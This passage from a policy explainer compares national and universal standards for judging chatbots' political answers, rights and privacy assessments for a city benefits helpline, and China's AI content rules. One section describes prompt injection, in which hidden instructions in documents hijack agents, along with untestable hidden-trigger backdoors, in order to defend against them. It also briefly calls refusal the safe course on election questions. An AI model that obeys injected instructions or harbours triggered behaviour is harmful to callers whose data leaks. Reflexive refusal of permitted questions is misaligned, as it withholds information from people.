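CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included four American models, but only as a reference. Those models presumably echoed some Party narratives too, since CAISI reported DeepSeek's count as a multiple of theirs. NIST's announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling the exercise a test of "American vs. adversary AI". The evaluation's questions may still be good. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* welcomed official testing of Chinese models, but asked whether a government that declares a model to reflect objective truth is pursuing a social agenda of its own.

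### Values without tests, and tests without laws

Other governments have tended either to write values into law without saying how to test a chatbot for them, or to test chatbots without a law that defines the right answers.

The European Union has done the first with its AI Act. Article 1 says the Act's purpose includes protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. But there is no official list of political questions, and the Act's ban on manipulative AI requires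 significant harm, so the ban would be hard to apply to a bland paragraph about Tiananmen. The European standard is the easiest of these to defend abroad because the Charter's article on expression closely follows the UN Covenant.

Russia's list is much further from the Covenant. A presidential decree of November 2022 set out "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The list also includes human rights. The decree guides general state policy and contains no method for scoring language models. A year later, President Putin complained at a Moscow conference that some Western generative models ignore or even "cancel" Russian culture. Part of this complaint is reasonable, since a model trained mostly on English text probably handles Russian literature less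 well. But an evaluator could also use "service to the fatherland" to justify marking down a frank answer about the war in Ukraine.

Taiwan and South Korea have applied national standards instead. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025 for security reasons. In November that year, its National Security Bureau published tests of five Chinese chatbots and warned that their answers favored Beijing's position on political questions, for example by stating that China's central government governs Taiwan. That is false as a description of who runs the island, so a universal accuracy test would also catch it.

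South Korea's intelligence service reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek's answers changed with the language of the question. It called kimchi a Korean dish when asked in Korean, but said kimchi came from China when asked in Chinese. Who owns shared traditions is a serious dispute between the two countries, so Korean officials knew to test a question that an outsider might have thought trivial. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign developers appoint a local representative, but it does not prescribe answers about food or history.

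Japan has been the least interested in a national test of values. Its AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use and sets no fines for developers. The ten headings in its AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide, which include fairness, privacy and the prevention of disinformation, would work equally well in a country such as Canada.

### When the American model is the foreign one

India and Turkey have held American models to national rules. In February 2024, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts called fascist, but it was evasive when the user asked the same about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of criminal law. Google said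 Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and that the company had worked to fix the problem.

On 1 March the ministry advised platforms to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry withdrew the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead. In its November 2025 guidelines, the Indian government said it would rely mainly on existing law and did not need a separate AI statute for now.

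This dispute mixed two complaints. One was about the model's uneven treatment of three politicians, which is a fault under any standard because nobody could defend it as a principle. The other was that the model had reported harsh criticism of the head of government, which it should be free to do under the Covenant's standard. Google also stopped Gemini from answering election questions in India that March. It had announced plans for such limits months earlier, so the minister's anger may not have been the cause, but refusing to answer was the safe course.

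In Turkey, Grok failed a genuine national standard that itself fails the universal test. In July 2025, it answered Turkish users with vulgar insults to President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered about fifty of the posts blocked to protect public order. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2021 that a conviction for this offence violated freedom of expression.

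In the same week, Grok posted antisemitic comments praising Hitler. Days later, xAI announced a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to an Associated Press report republished by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. Not all foreign objections to Grok come from easily offended politicians. Hickok also mentions an investigation in Europe and removals from the market in Asia.

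### Is the American rule a censorship law?

Critics of the American order often say that Washington is now doing what Beijing does. If so, it would be inconsistent to count Chinese law against Chinese models and ignore American law when buying American ones. In an Associated Press report, Jim Secreto, a former official in the Biden administration, compared the order to China's playbook of using state power "to stamp out what it sees as disfavored viewpoints". Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, replied that the order does not tell companies to produce or avoid any particular output, and that they may even keep an ideological agenda if they disclose it.

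| | US purchasing rule | China's content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | Companies offering AI services to the public in China, and their users |
| Purchase condition or general ban | Purchase condition | Condition for serving the public at all |
| Viewpoint named | DEI as a "dogma" in the order; none in the later guidance or GSA clause | "Core socialist values", which services must uphold |
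| Penalties | Suspension or loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model (GSA caps this at 25% of the order) | Orders to correct, suspension of the service, prosecution in serious cases |
| Access to courts | The order creates no enforceable rights, but companies can bring constitutional claims before independent judges | Companies can sue an agency, but courts are under Party leadership and do not strike down laws |

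The most important difference is in the first two rows. An American company that ignores the order loses federal customers but can still sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that ignores its rules cannot lawfully serve the Chinese public. The Chinese duty also extends to users, as an analysis in Lawfare points out. Under the American order, private citizens can use or build a model as "woke" as they like.

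The purchase condition could affect more than the models agencies buy, though, because companies generally train one model for all their customers and the order covers how a model is developed as well as what an agency receives. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) suggests that the size of federal purchasing could spread the rule across the industry. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told the Associated Press that leading labs would end up changing their speech to suit the politics of the moment. Comparing models' answers before and after the order would test this prediction.

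The American order most resembles China's rules in singling out ideas by name and leaving their boundaries vague, although China prescribes an ideology while the order forbids one and asks for neutrality. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that "top-down" and "bias" have no formal definitions, which leaves this and later administrations free to interpret them. A cautious developer might respond to this vagueness by avoiding the subject, much as Chinese developers do.

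Lawyers disagree about whether the American rule is constitutional. *Vast procurement powers of US on display* (Hughes, 2025) explains that the government may not ban a viewpoint by law but may choose what to spend money on. R Street thought a conflict with the First Amendment unlikely because the order does not directly regulate models. A Brookings commentary called the policy top-down censorship and a violation of the amendment. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to set terms for what it funds, but held in 2013 that it could not make grant recipients adopt its views as their own. A case against the AI rule would probably depend on whether the rule controls only the product that agencies buy or also what the company says to everyone else.

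American companies can at least challenge their government in court. The best evidence comes from a different dispute, which Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military uses of its models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court in Washington upheld another under a different law. American firms can therefore face heavy penalties for defying the government, but they sometimes win in court, which is hard to imagine for DeepSeek in Beijing.

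The American rule is much weaker than China's on these five points, so the two are not equivalent. However, a buyer in a third country has no more reason to adopt one government's list of ideas it considers bad than the other's. The comparison also covers only rules, and a model from a country with mild rules can still be evasive. The only way to find out is to ask the model questions.

### Choosing the standard for each question

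An evaluator can use both universal and national standards in one assessment by sorting the questions individually. For each question, the evaluator imagines the same behaviour with the countries changed. The question belongs in the universal part if the evaluator would give the same mark whichever government was involved, including its own, and can point to a right that its own state has accepted. All other questions go in the national part, where the evaluator names the law or public body behind each expected answer and reports the score separately.

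Hiding a massacre by soldiers, leaking personal data, and giving worse medical advice to one ethnic group all pass this check easily. Changing a factual answer depending on the language of the question also passes. The Korean finding about kimchi therefore belongs in the universal part even though only Koreans thought to look for it, which shows that local experts can write questions for a universal standard.

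The national part would cover limits on hate speech that differ between democracies, official names, election rules, "democratic values" and positions on DEI. It can also cover skill in the local language, since every country wants it but each needs its own test. Terms about a developer's ownership or home jurisdiction also belong in the national part, because they concern a government's relations with another state rather than the model's answers.

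Some subjects need to be split into a question of fact and a question of national usage. A model asked about Taiwan should be able to explain that the island has its own elected government and that Beijing claims it, and an evaluator in any country can check whether the answer is accurate. Whether a form should read "Taiwan", "Chinese Taipei" or "Taiwan, Province of China" depends on who issues the form. A Kenyan council would follow Kenya's official usage and state that it had done so. If a Taiwanese city later wanted to reuse the assessment, it could keep the first question and replace the second.

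CAISI could turn its test from a national standard into a universal one and keep every question about China. It would have to add misleading narratives from other governments, starting with American ones such as the claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons, and mark every model by the same rules.

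## Assessing human rights and privacy before a model is used

A buyer that has chosen a standard has to apply it to a particular use, because the same model may be harmless for drafting letters about parking and risky for advising people who are behind with the rent. Suppose a city of 300,000 people in an EU country wants a chatbot for its benefits helpline, to answer questions about housing benefit, disability support and family allowances. The city is considering a Chinese open-weight model and an American hosted one. Callers would tell the chatbot about their debts, illnesses, divorces and immigration status, even when their questions didn't require it.

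A pre-use assessment is a structured review of how such a system could affect people's rights, which the buyer completes before deploying anything. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out one of the fullest methods. (The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. HUDERIA stands for a risk and impact assessment covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law.)

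### The HUDERIA method

First, a team with technical and non-technical members describes what the system is for, what data it will use, whom it could affect and how much control people will keep over it. The team then lists risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm that do not necessarily cause it. Some come from the setting (people on benefits have little money to fall back on if the system makes a mistake), some from how developers built the model, and some from how the buyer will run it.

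This definition suits foreign models well because the team is supposed to describe the legal environment where developers build the system as well as the one where people use it. The team would treat China's content rules as a condition that raises the chance of harm and weigh them with everything else. That is close to the mildest view of what makes a censorship law "decisive". But HUDERIA's detailed question about law covers only the sector where the buyer will use the system, so the city has to add its own question about the developer's home law.

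Next, the team compares the planned use with a list of 17 areas of concern, including privacy, equality and access to justice, and decides whether to continue. HUDERIA includes a set of "zero questions" at this point, about whether existing technology or ordinary staff would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough, and whether the city has the people and money to manage the risks. If two more staff on the phones would help residents more than any chatbot, the city no longer needs to consider the developer's nationality.

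The Council of Europe gives an example close to the helpline, in which a municipal housing office uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears, eviction notices and complaints. It lists this as an example of short-term effects. The effects of most conversations may be short-term, but a tenant who misses the deadline for contesting an eviction because of a bad answer could suffer for years. The city should therefore rate the consequences of a bad answer, not the length of the exchange.

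The team can then consult people the system could affect, especially those who are most at risk and have least influence over it. It also considers what its own members are likely to overlook because of their background or training. For the helpline, consultation would mean talking to disabled claimants, recent migrants and the staff who answer the phones now. Under HUDERIA, the buyer decides whether to consult anyone, which is a weakness because busy officials tend to skip optional steps.

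Amsterdam's experience with an older kind of AI shows why consultation and trials are worthwhile. The city built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project, and early tests found that the model wrongly flagged too many migrants. Engineers adjusted it, but in a live pilot in 2023 it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city abandoned it. Foreign law did not cause the failure, since the model was Dutch.

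The team rates each possible harm on four variables:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm would be for the people it reaches, including those whom it would hurt most.
- **Scope** is how many people it would reach and for how long.
- **Reversibility** is how far, and with how much effort, they could return to their earlier situation.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is, judged from data, expert opinion or both.

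The first three together make up severity. Suppose the helpline handles 40,000 conversations a year and gives a seriously wrong answer in 2% of them, and that one in ten of those answers costs a household money. That makes 800 seriously wrong answers and 80 households losing money each year, a scope that is hard to see from an accuracy rate of 98%.

HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula for combining the ratings, but it suggests taking account of grave harms to a few people as well as mild harms to many. Multiplying the scores would not do this, because on scales from one to five, a trivial annoyance for everyone (1 × 5) would score the same as ruin for one family (5 × 1), although the city should respond to them differently.

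For each harm, the team then tries first to avoid it, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and last to pay compensation. The city could avoid leaks of case files by never connecting the chatbot to them. It could reduce wrong answers by making the chatbot quote the city's published rules, restore a lost claim by accepting a late application, and compensate a family that had already been harmed by a wrong answer.

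Finally, the team repeats the assessment when circumstances change. For a foreign model, these changes should include a new version, a move to another hosting company and a change in the law of the developer's home country. A hosted model needs checking more often than downloaded weights because it can change without notice.

### Which assessments are compulsory

HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, even for states that join the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention requires its parties to manage AI risks but lets them choose the method. There is little public evidence about how well HUDERIA works. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments*, a blog post from an auditing company, mentions pilots but reports no results. According to a notice on fundsforNGOs, a training academy for 40 people from 20 local and regional authorities was taking applications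 until July 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* records that an online tool was still under discussion in February 2026.

The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 27*, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The requirement also covers lenders that score people's credit and companies that price life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* gives social services and housing as examples of public services.

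The assessment has six parts. The buyer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system could affect, what specific harms they face, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The buyer then sends the results to the authority that supervises the market. The assessment is shorter than HUDERIA and has no consultation step or formula for severity, but officials cannot choose to skip the assessment.

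Whether the duty would cover the helpline depends on its design. The Act's high-risk uses include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. A chatbot that only explains the rules probably falls outside this category, one that decides claims falls inside it, and one that tells a caller "you don't qualify" is a borderline case.

The amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 24 July 2026, also postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by then are exempt from the high-risk rules unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the relevant date is when the first unit of a given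 type went on sale. A city could therefore buy a helpline in 2028 and have until 2030 to comply if another city had bought the same design in 2027. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change and end the grace period.

Campaign groups think this encourages companies to rush products out. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from nine organisations, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment but warns that buyers may cross-refer to a data protection assessment and do little else. The warning is reasonable. As the law firm Freshfields explains, a data protection assessment deals with risks from processing personal data, while the rights assessment also covers free expression, access to justice and good administration. A model that refuses to discuss a political subject isn't misusing anyone's data, so only the rights assessment would catch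 the refusal.

The data protection assessment is the part that the city is already legally required to do. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires it before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. A system that handles thousands of callers' health and debt problems almost certainly meets that test. If a high risk remains after the city has done what it can to reduce it, the city must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

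Outside Europe, UNESCO published an ethical impact assessment in 2023 to help governments apply its recommendation on AI. It is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, who are expected to justify using AI at all before working through principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. The US State Department published a human rights profile in July 2024 that fitted rights into the four functions of NIST's risk framework (govern, map, measure and manage). The profile is now in the department's archive of the Biden years. Neither document has legal force, and neither has produced a widely known verdict on a language model. Canada has gone further by requiring its federal departments, since 2020, to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before automating decisions about people and to publish the result, which shows how officials rated the system.

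Governments could use purchasing to make voluntary methods compulsory without new legislation. In 2025, the UN's working group on business and human rights called on states to build human rights checks into AI procurement. A group of public buyers backed by the European Commission has published template contract clauses, and a coalition of American local governments led by San José offers a standard fact sheet for sellers to fill in about their systems. All of these depend on a buyer putting them into a contract, which works for a hosted service. But a city that downloads free weights has no contract with the developer, so it can bind only the company that installs or hosts the model.

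### When the developer discloses little

A buyer can describe its own callers and staff, but it depends on the developer for much of the other information it needs. HUDERIA's questions about design cover whether the training data represent the people affected, how workers labelled the data, what personal information was included, and how thoroughly the model was tested. Article 27 likewise requires buyers to use information from the system's provider. But the AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from much of the duty to document them, unless the models are powerful enough to pose systemic risks. The company that builds the helpline may therefore be held responsible for a model it knows little about.

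The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, 31 models had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one at or before launch. Another 813 had no safety disclosure, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

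These figures cover only published results, and the companies may have tested models privately. They also count every release equally, so the rate for the main models could be higher than 3.6% if many releases were minor variants. They include no matching count for American companies, so they don't measure the gap between the two countries. Still, a buyer who picks a Chinese model at launch will probably find no published safety results for it.

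According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and found serious risks, but it anonymised most of the results. The city therefore could not look up the model it was considering. Chinese tests may also not cover what the city needs to know. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that the authorities they answer to focus mainly on information security and content. A model can pass those tests even if nobody has checked whether it explains disability benefits correctly.

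Disclosure varies by company too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. CAISI, an American agency, has also assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, using its own tests as well as the developer's figures. The agency has its own interests in such a comparison, but a city can still reuse the security tests. American developers deserve scrutiny as well, because the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest performers lacked independent oversight.

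HUDERIA sensibly treats missing evaluation as a risk factor in itself. Where the city has no evidence, it should write "unknown" in the box, assume harm is more likely until it has some, and run its own test where it can. For example, it can put 500 real questions from past callers to each model fairly cheaply. Some boxes will stay "unknown" because the city can't find out what personal data a developer used in training.

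### Where the prompts go

For privacy, the way the city reaches the model matters more than the name of the model.

When someone uses a developer's own app, encryption protects their messages from eavesdroppers on the way to the developer's servers, but in an ordinary service those servers must decrypt the messages before the model can process them. The company may then log the conversation, let staff review it, use it for training or share it with suppliers. DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores personal data in China. Stored conversations are at risk from security failures as well as from states. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password, containing more than a million log entries, including some chat histories.

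When a third party hosts an open-weight model, users' text goes to that company, and the developer gets no copy. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 this way within days of it becoming famous. The host's country and suppliers then matter. A routing service such as OpenRouter adds another step, because it can pass the same request to any of several hosts, one of which may be the developer. A city that uses such a service should list the hosts it accepts and block the others.

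If a city runs the model on its own machines, conversations stay there, but the city is responsible for everything it would otherwise pay a host to do. This includes deleting old conversations and preventing staff from reading private details, such as residents' debts.

### Who can compel access

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 tells organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and the Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or criminal cases. These laws mention approval procedures and citizens' rights, and some scholars think foreigners exaggerate how sweeping the intelligence law is. But the agencies do not need a judge's permission, and a foreign user has no realistic way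 to challenge a request. China's foreign ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but this does little to address concerns about what the law allows.

US authorities generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of stored messages in a criminal case. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends such orders to data that a provider under US jurisdiction holds abroad. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft France's head of legal affairs to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. The executive could not give that guarantee but said no such transfer had ever happened. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress must periodically renew, has also let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

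Private lawsuits can also expose records. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order, which ended that September, exempted business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would keep none of their data. Because a court can override a company's promise to delete conversations, it is safer not to store them at all.

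A European city faces a similar kind of risk from American and Chinese companies, because each government can obtain data that its companies hold, but the safeguards differ. American companies can and do contest orders before independent judges, and many publish counts of the requests they receive. Since 2023, the EU has allowed data transfers to American companies that join a certification scheme, after its highest court struck down two earlier arrangements over surveillance. The EU has not approved a similar arrangement for China.

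Companies that send European data to China must show that it will have essentially the same protection there as in the EU. The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because the company had not shown this for European data that staff in China could access remotely. TikTok's own analysis had concluded that several Chinese security laws differed materially from EU standards. TikTok appealed the decision.

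Here, a home state's law can settle the matter by itself, regardless of the model's test results. But the law in question governs state access to data, not censorship, and it is decisive only if personal data reach a company subject to it.

### Three privacy cases against DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority acted first. In late January 2025, it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it used emergency powers to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. About a year later,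 DeepSeek settled a separate Italian consumer case by promising clearer warnings about false answers, so it had evidently become more willing to deal with Italian regulators.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 on the recommendation of the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the consent that Korean privacy law requires. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the service, and that it had stopped sending prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent. DeepSeek also added a Korean privacy policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training, and downloads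 resumed on 28 April.

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet the EU's conditions for transferring user data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did none of these. In June, Kamp concluded that the transfers broke Article 46 of the GDPR because DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's, and because Chinese authorities had wide powers over data held by Chinese companies. She then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies must review such a report promptly, but they decide whether to block the app.

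The three regulators found that DeepSeek, which had millions of foreign users, had neglected basic duties to them. None found that Chinese intelligence had read anyone's chats, which would be harder to prove. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was passing user information to Beijing's surveillance system, but the US government has published no evidence for this.

The Korean and German cases also involved different objections. The Korean commission objected mainly to things DeepSeek had done, most of which the company could put right. Kamp objected partly to powers of the Chinese state, which no company can change by rewriting its privacy policy. All three cases concern DeepSeek's own service and give no reason to object to a copy of its weights running on a city's server.

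### What to test when the weights run locally

The software that runs a model can send data out, even though the weights alone cannot, so the city's technicians should record every outgoing connection while the system runs and then check that it still works with the internet disconnected. They should also check the file format, because some older formats can run hidden commands when someone loads them, while the newer "safetensors" format stores only the numbers and their labels. Some models also come with the developer's own code, which someone needs to read before running it.

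Models sometimes repeat fragments of their training text, including names and addresses, so testers should try to draw out personal data with leading prompts. The city must also avoid adding to this risk by training the model further on old case files, because a caller might then be able to extract another resident's details.

A helpline that can look up records or send emails creates a larger risk, because an attacker can hide instructions in a message or an uploaded document and the model may follow them as if they came from the city. NIST's September 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the American models it tested. This is a security weakness, not evidence of spying, but the effect on a caller whose file leaks is the same. Newer models may do better, so the city needs to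 repeat the test on the version it plans to use.

No test can prove that a model lacks a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase would trigger. Limiting the damage is more practical, because a chatbot that cannot read case files or contact the outside world cannot leak much, whoever trained it.

### The benefits helpline

HUDERIA provides a blank table with columns for the area of concern, the risk, the result of the assessment and the response. The city might fill it in as follows for the Chinese open-weight model, with illustrative ratings.

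| Area of concern | Possible harm | Severity (scale; scope; reversibility) | Likelihood | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A foreign state obtains callers' health, debt or immigration details | High; every caller; irreversible | Unknown with the developer's service, low with a European host, very low on city servers | Avoid: rule out the developer's service |
| Privacy | An attacker tricks the chatbot into revealing another resident's file | High; potentially thousands; irreversible | High if it can open files | Avoid: give it no access to files |
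| Social protection | A wrong answer costs a household its benefit | High; about 80 households a year; partly reversible | High | Reduce: quote official rules. Restore: accept late claims |
| Equality | Answers are worse in Arabic or Turkish than in the national language | Medium to high; one caller in five; partly reversible | Unknown | Reduce: put the same questions in every language and send weak ones to staff |
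| Expression and information | A Uyghur refugee asks what proof of persecution a residence-based benefit needs, and the chatbot refuses or gives Beijing's account | High; very few; partly reversible | Unknown | Reduce: test before launch and pass such calls to staff |
| Access to justice | A caller cannot prove what the chatbot said | Medium; anyone who appeals; reversible | Medium | Avoid: give each caller a transcript and a staff contact |

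Most of these rows would be the same for a model from any country. In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners that used Microsoft's technology. The Markup found the next year that it gave incorrect advice that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. The developer's nationality mainly affects the first row and the one about the refugee. The city can largely avoid the first problem by rejecting the developer's own service, but this doesn't solve the refugee's problem because the model's political biases remain when it runs on the city's servers.

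The responses can also conflict. The city may be able to afford only a small model on its own machines, and small models usually make more mistakes. If the local model gave seriously wrong answers to 3% of past questions and the larger American service to 2%, then on the earlier assumptions the local model would produce 400 more wrong answers a year and cost 40 more households money. It would also protect every caller from an American order, though such an order will probably never come. The city could reasonably choose either, although a European company hosting a larger open-weight model might offer a better balance than both.

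The entry for the refugee is still incomplete. To replace "unknown" with a rating, the city has to learn which subjects Chinese law requires developers to control, and then ask the model about them.

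## What Chinese law requires of AI models and where the controls sit

An honest answer to the Uyghur refugee would probably mention mass detention in Xinjiang, and Chinese regulators could punish a company whose chatbot gave that answer to the public in China. The rules are a short 2023 regulation, which lists the content companies must prevent, and a 2025 technical standard, which turns that list into tests with pass marks.

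### The 2023 regulation

Seven central government agencies, led by China's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party adopted these twelve values in 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Values such as harmony are too vague to grade a chatbot's answers against, so the list of banned content that follows matters more in practice. It includes inciting subversion or separatism, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, and spreading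 "fake and harmful information".

Most governments restrict some of these things. The ban on harming the nation's image goes furthest because it makes no exception for true statements. Other provisions call for accurate answers and truthful, objective and diverse training data, but the regulation has no rule for cases where accuracy and the national image conflict.

Article 9 makes a company responsible as the producer of its service's content, so it can't defend itself as a mere carrier of other people's words. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. The regulation therefore calls for controls in both the model and the service around it.

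Article 17 requires a security assessment and an official filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general-purpose chatbot. Ablove and colleagues report that regulators ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI in July 2023 for not meeting legal requirements. The government had approved 188 providers by 2024.

The regulation refers to other laws for penalties, starting with the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI and raised the maximum fine for operators that fail to stop prohibited content. In the most serious cases, the fine can now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

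### The national standard and its pass marks

Before training a model on a phrase like "social stability", a developer must decide which answers threaten it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It specifies how many questions a company must ask and how many answers must pass, but doesn't settle which individual sentences are a threat.

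The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them come under core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to individuals, including breaches of privacy. The last two are serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive fields such as medicine. A buyer in Brazil or Kenya would want to test for most of these. The company then builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly.

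| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the 17 core-values and discrimination risks | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

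The last test helps explain how Chinese models behave. The model has to answer nearly all the questions in that bank without harming the national image, so a company cannot pass by having its model decline every question about Chinese history. A fluent, favourable paragraph meets both requirements, and R1's stock statements fit this pattern. DeepSeek released R1 before the standard existed, but an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, had set out much the same tests in February 2024. The link between the tests and R1's statements is an inference, since DeepSeek has not published its reasons for training R1 this way.

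The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A company therefore can't train an uncensored model and rely on a filter to catch the forbidden answers. It has to build much of the control into the weights that foreign users download.

However, the pass mark allows many failures. Suppose a company includes only the minimum of 400 core-values questions among its 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them, and the model could fail half of those and still score 90%, as long as it failed nothing else. The refusal test is stricter, but it covers only questions that are obviously extreme or meant to provoke illegal answers. A cautious company also needs filters for other questions. The standard requires software that checks what users type, and it calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly.

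The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its stated purpose includes supporting the official filing process, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that published the English translation, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

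### Weights published abroad

It is unclear whether any of this applies to a model that someone downloads in Nairobi. Article 2 limits the regulation to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and researchers that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface, but does not mention downloadable files. People in mainland China cannot normally open Hugging Face, so it is hard to describe Alibaba's uploads of weights to the site as a service to them. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report from the news site anoni.net, found no provision specifically about publishing weights. Article 20 covers cross-border services, but only those entering China from abroad.

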